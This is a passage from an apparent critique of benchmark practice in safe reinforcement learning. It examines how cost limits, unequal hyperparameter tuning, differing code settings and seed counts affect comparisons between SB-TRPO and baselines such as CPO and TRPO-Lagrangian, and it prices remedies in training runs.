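With a limit of 15, C-TRPO is about as safe as SB-TRPO and trails it by 0.4 instead of 3.8. Both have a standard deviation of 0.5 over five seeds, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. But on Swimmer, the baselines had almost no safe episodes with a limit of 15, so this limit does not suit every task.

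Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive limit confuses the task's definition with an algorithm setting. But a researcher could treat the limit as a setting, like β, and still judge every agent by whether it had any violations. Tuning the limit would then adjust how cautious the baselines are, much as β does for SB-TRPO. In SB-TRPO's favour, a single value of β worked on all seven tasks.

A cost limit of zero can even make a method's objective undefined. GUARD includes IPO, which adds the term log(d − J_c)/t to the objective, where d is the cost limit, J_c is the agent's cost and t is a constant. This term drops steeply as the cost approaches the limit from below. If d is 0 and the agent has any cost at all, d − J_c is negative and its logarithm is undefined. The code must handle this case somehow, but GUARD's main text doesn't explain how. Zhao and colleagues found that IPO had the worst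 reward and safety of their three Lagrangian-based methods, but that result may be due more to the workaround than to the idea behind IPO.

In the Seaquest tests, the methods' limits are in different units. RECREG replaces an action if the estimated probability that it leads to a violation is above 0.01. The Lagrangian version of DreamerV3 has an expected cost limit of 1.0. If each violation costs 1, this limit allows an average of one violation per episode. If the code multiplies costs by 10, the coefficient listed in the paper, the limit allows an average of one violation every ten episodes.

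RECREG earned more reward than the baselines and had a low violation rate, so it works well at its own setting. Because each method was run with only one limit, the experiment cannot show which method would earn more reward at an equal violation rate.

### Unequal tuning

Wagner and colleagues tried values of β from 0.6 to 0.9 and chose 0.75, while the baselines kept their defaults. This was a small search, and a higher β mainly exchanges reward for safety. It probably explains little of SB-TRPO's lead over baselines that earned almost nothing. Three numerical settings also differ, although the paper describes most of SB-TRPO's settings as inherited from related methods:

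| | SB-TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient iterations | 50 | 15 |
| Damping | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Line-search attempts | 100 | 15 |

In a direction where the KL matrix H is 0.001, for example, damping reduces the step to 5 percent of its undamped length in SB-TRPO and 1 percent in the baselines. Each failed line-search attempt shortens the step by a fifth. The baselines stop searching at about 4 percent of the original length, while SB-TRPO can try much shorter steps. Testing CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian with SB-TRPO's values on all seven tasks, with five seeds each, would take 70 runs.

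SB-TRPO's main version also estimates advantages from recorded returns alone (a Monte Carlo estimate), while all ten baselines use GAE with a value network. When Wagner and colleagues switched SB-TRPO to GAE on the Car robot's Goal task and kept β the same, safe reward rose from 1.4 to 5.9 and the share of safe episodes fell from 0.66 to 0.40. With β at 0.8, the GAE version came close to the original, with a safe reward of 2.3 and a share of 0.62. The same β can therefore produce very different levels of caution, depending on the advantage estimator.

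Chemingui and colleagues used default settings except for EVO, and did no tuning for individual tasks. EVO's code left nine settings undocumented, so they took some values from the EVO paper, ran a limited search over the rest, and kept the configuration with the best balance of reward and safety. On the Point robot's Goal task, EVO and SteinGate each stayed within the limit in about 99 percent of late episodes, but EVO's average return in feasible episodes was 3.7, compared with 9.8 for SteinGate. This is good evidence against that configuration of EVO but weaker evidence against EVO itself, because a wider search might have found a less cautious configuration.

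GUARD tunes the settings specific to each method, such as the multiplier's learning rate. CPO has no learned multiplier, so tuning that rate cannot help it. Two other methods, Safety Layer and USL, correct individual actions after the policy proposes them. They spend the first third of training on unconstrained TRPO to collect data for predicting costs.

The warm-up can distort their cost rate, which covers the whole of training. If TRPO's cost rate is steady and the measurement includes the warm-up, a method with no cost after the warm-up would still score a third of TRPO's rate. A method with 40 percent of TRPO's cost after the warm-up would score 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6 of TRPO's rate, while a Lagrangian method with 40 percent throughout would score 0.4.

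This may help explain why GUARD ranks the two methods inconsistently. In its overview, GUARD reports that they reduce cost better than CPO and the Lagrangian methods, but its later comparison of average scores, including the cost rate, ranks them last for safety. The choice of robots also matters, because both methods work better on simple robots than on complex ones.

### Remedies and their cost in training runs

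The SB-TRPO comparison covers 11 methods on 7 tasks with 5 seeds, for a total of 385 runs of 20 million steps each. The table shows how many runs each remedy would add to a study of that size.

| Remedy | Additional runs |
|---|---|
| One codebase for all methods | 0 if it already contains the baselines |
| Checking two baselines in a second codebase | 70 |
| Two-by-two test with one baseline | 70 |
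| Two-by-two test with all ten baselines | 385 |
| Ten settings per method and task, two seeds each | 1,540 |
| 20 seeds instead of 5 | 1,155 |

Wagner and colleagues measured that PPO-Lagrangian's updates took about 12 times as long as TRPO-Lagrangian's, so the same number of runs takes longer with PPO-Lagrangian.

A shared codebase removes many accidental differences between methods with little effort, but every method built on it shares its faults, and the same fault can harm one method more than another. For example, the unit mismatch in OmniSafe's CPO probably hurts SteinGate less than CPO, because SteinGate uses its own gate to control when reward optimization is limited. Running CPO and one other important baseline in a second, independent codebase would help reveal such problems.

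In a two-by-two test, researchers run the new method and one baseline, each with and without the code-level additions, as Engstrom and colleagues did with PPO and TRPO. With seven tasks and five seeds, the test needs 140 runs, but the original comparison between the new method and the baseline already supplies 70. If the new method wins both with and without the additions, the additions cannot explain its lead, but if the winner changes, the ranking depends on them.

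The test evaluates the additions together, so it cannot show which one matters. Testing every combination of three additions for two methods would take 560 runs. The basic version is still worth running because it directly tests whether a new method's lead depends on its code.

Equal tuning takes the most computation of the remedies in the table and is hard to define. Ten trials cover a method with one important setting much better than a method with five. Researchers also have to tune shared settings, such as the KL limit, separately for each method, or the search will miss cases where a method like CPO may need shorter steps. Tuning on only two tasks and using the resulting settings everywhere reduces the number of runs from 1,540 to 440. The study then measures how well one fixed setting works across tasks, not the best result possible on each.

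After any hyperparameter search, the final results need new seeds. If ten equally good settings are each run with two seeds, and single runs have a standard deviation of 1, the best two-seed average will be about 1.1 above the true value on average. Reporting that average would overstate the method's performance, and the bias would be larger for methods given more trials.

More seeds reduce random error but don't correct for a stronger backbone or an unsuitable default. Quadrupling the number of seeds halves the width of a confidence interval, but whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the gap between methods. On the Car robot's Goal task, SB-TRPO had a safe reward of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and CPO had −0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Five seeds are enough to establish a gap that large.

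PPO-Lagrangian scored 1.2 on the same task, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the true gap were 0.2, each method would need about 160 seeds for a 95 percent interval to exclude zero. The difference in safety is clearer, since 66 percent of episodes were safe with SB-TRPO and 45 percent with PPO-Lagrangian, but with five seeds its interval only just excludes zero. Researchers with a limited budget can therefore start with five seeds, publish the intervals, and use additional runs for the close comparisons that matter to their conclusions.
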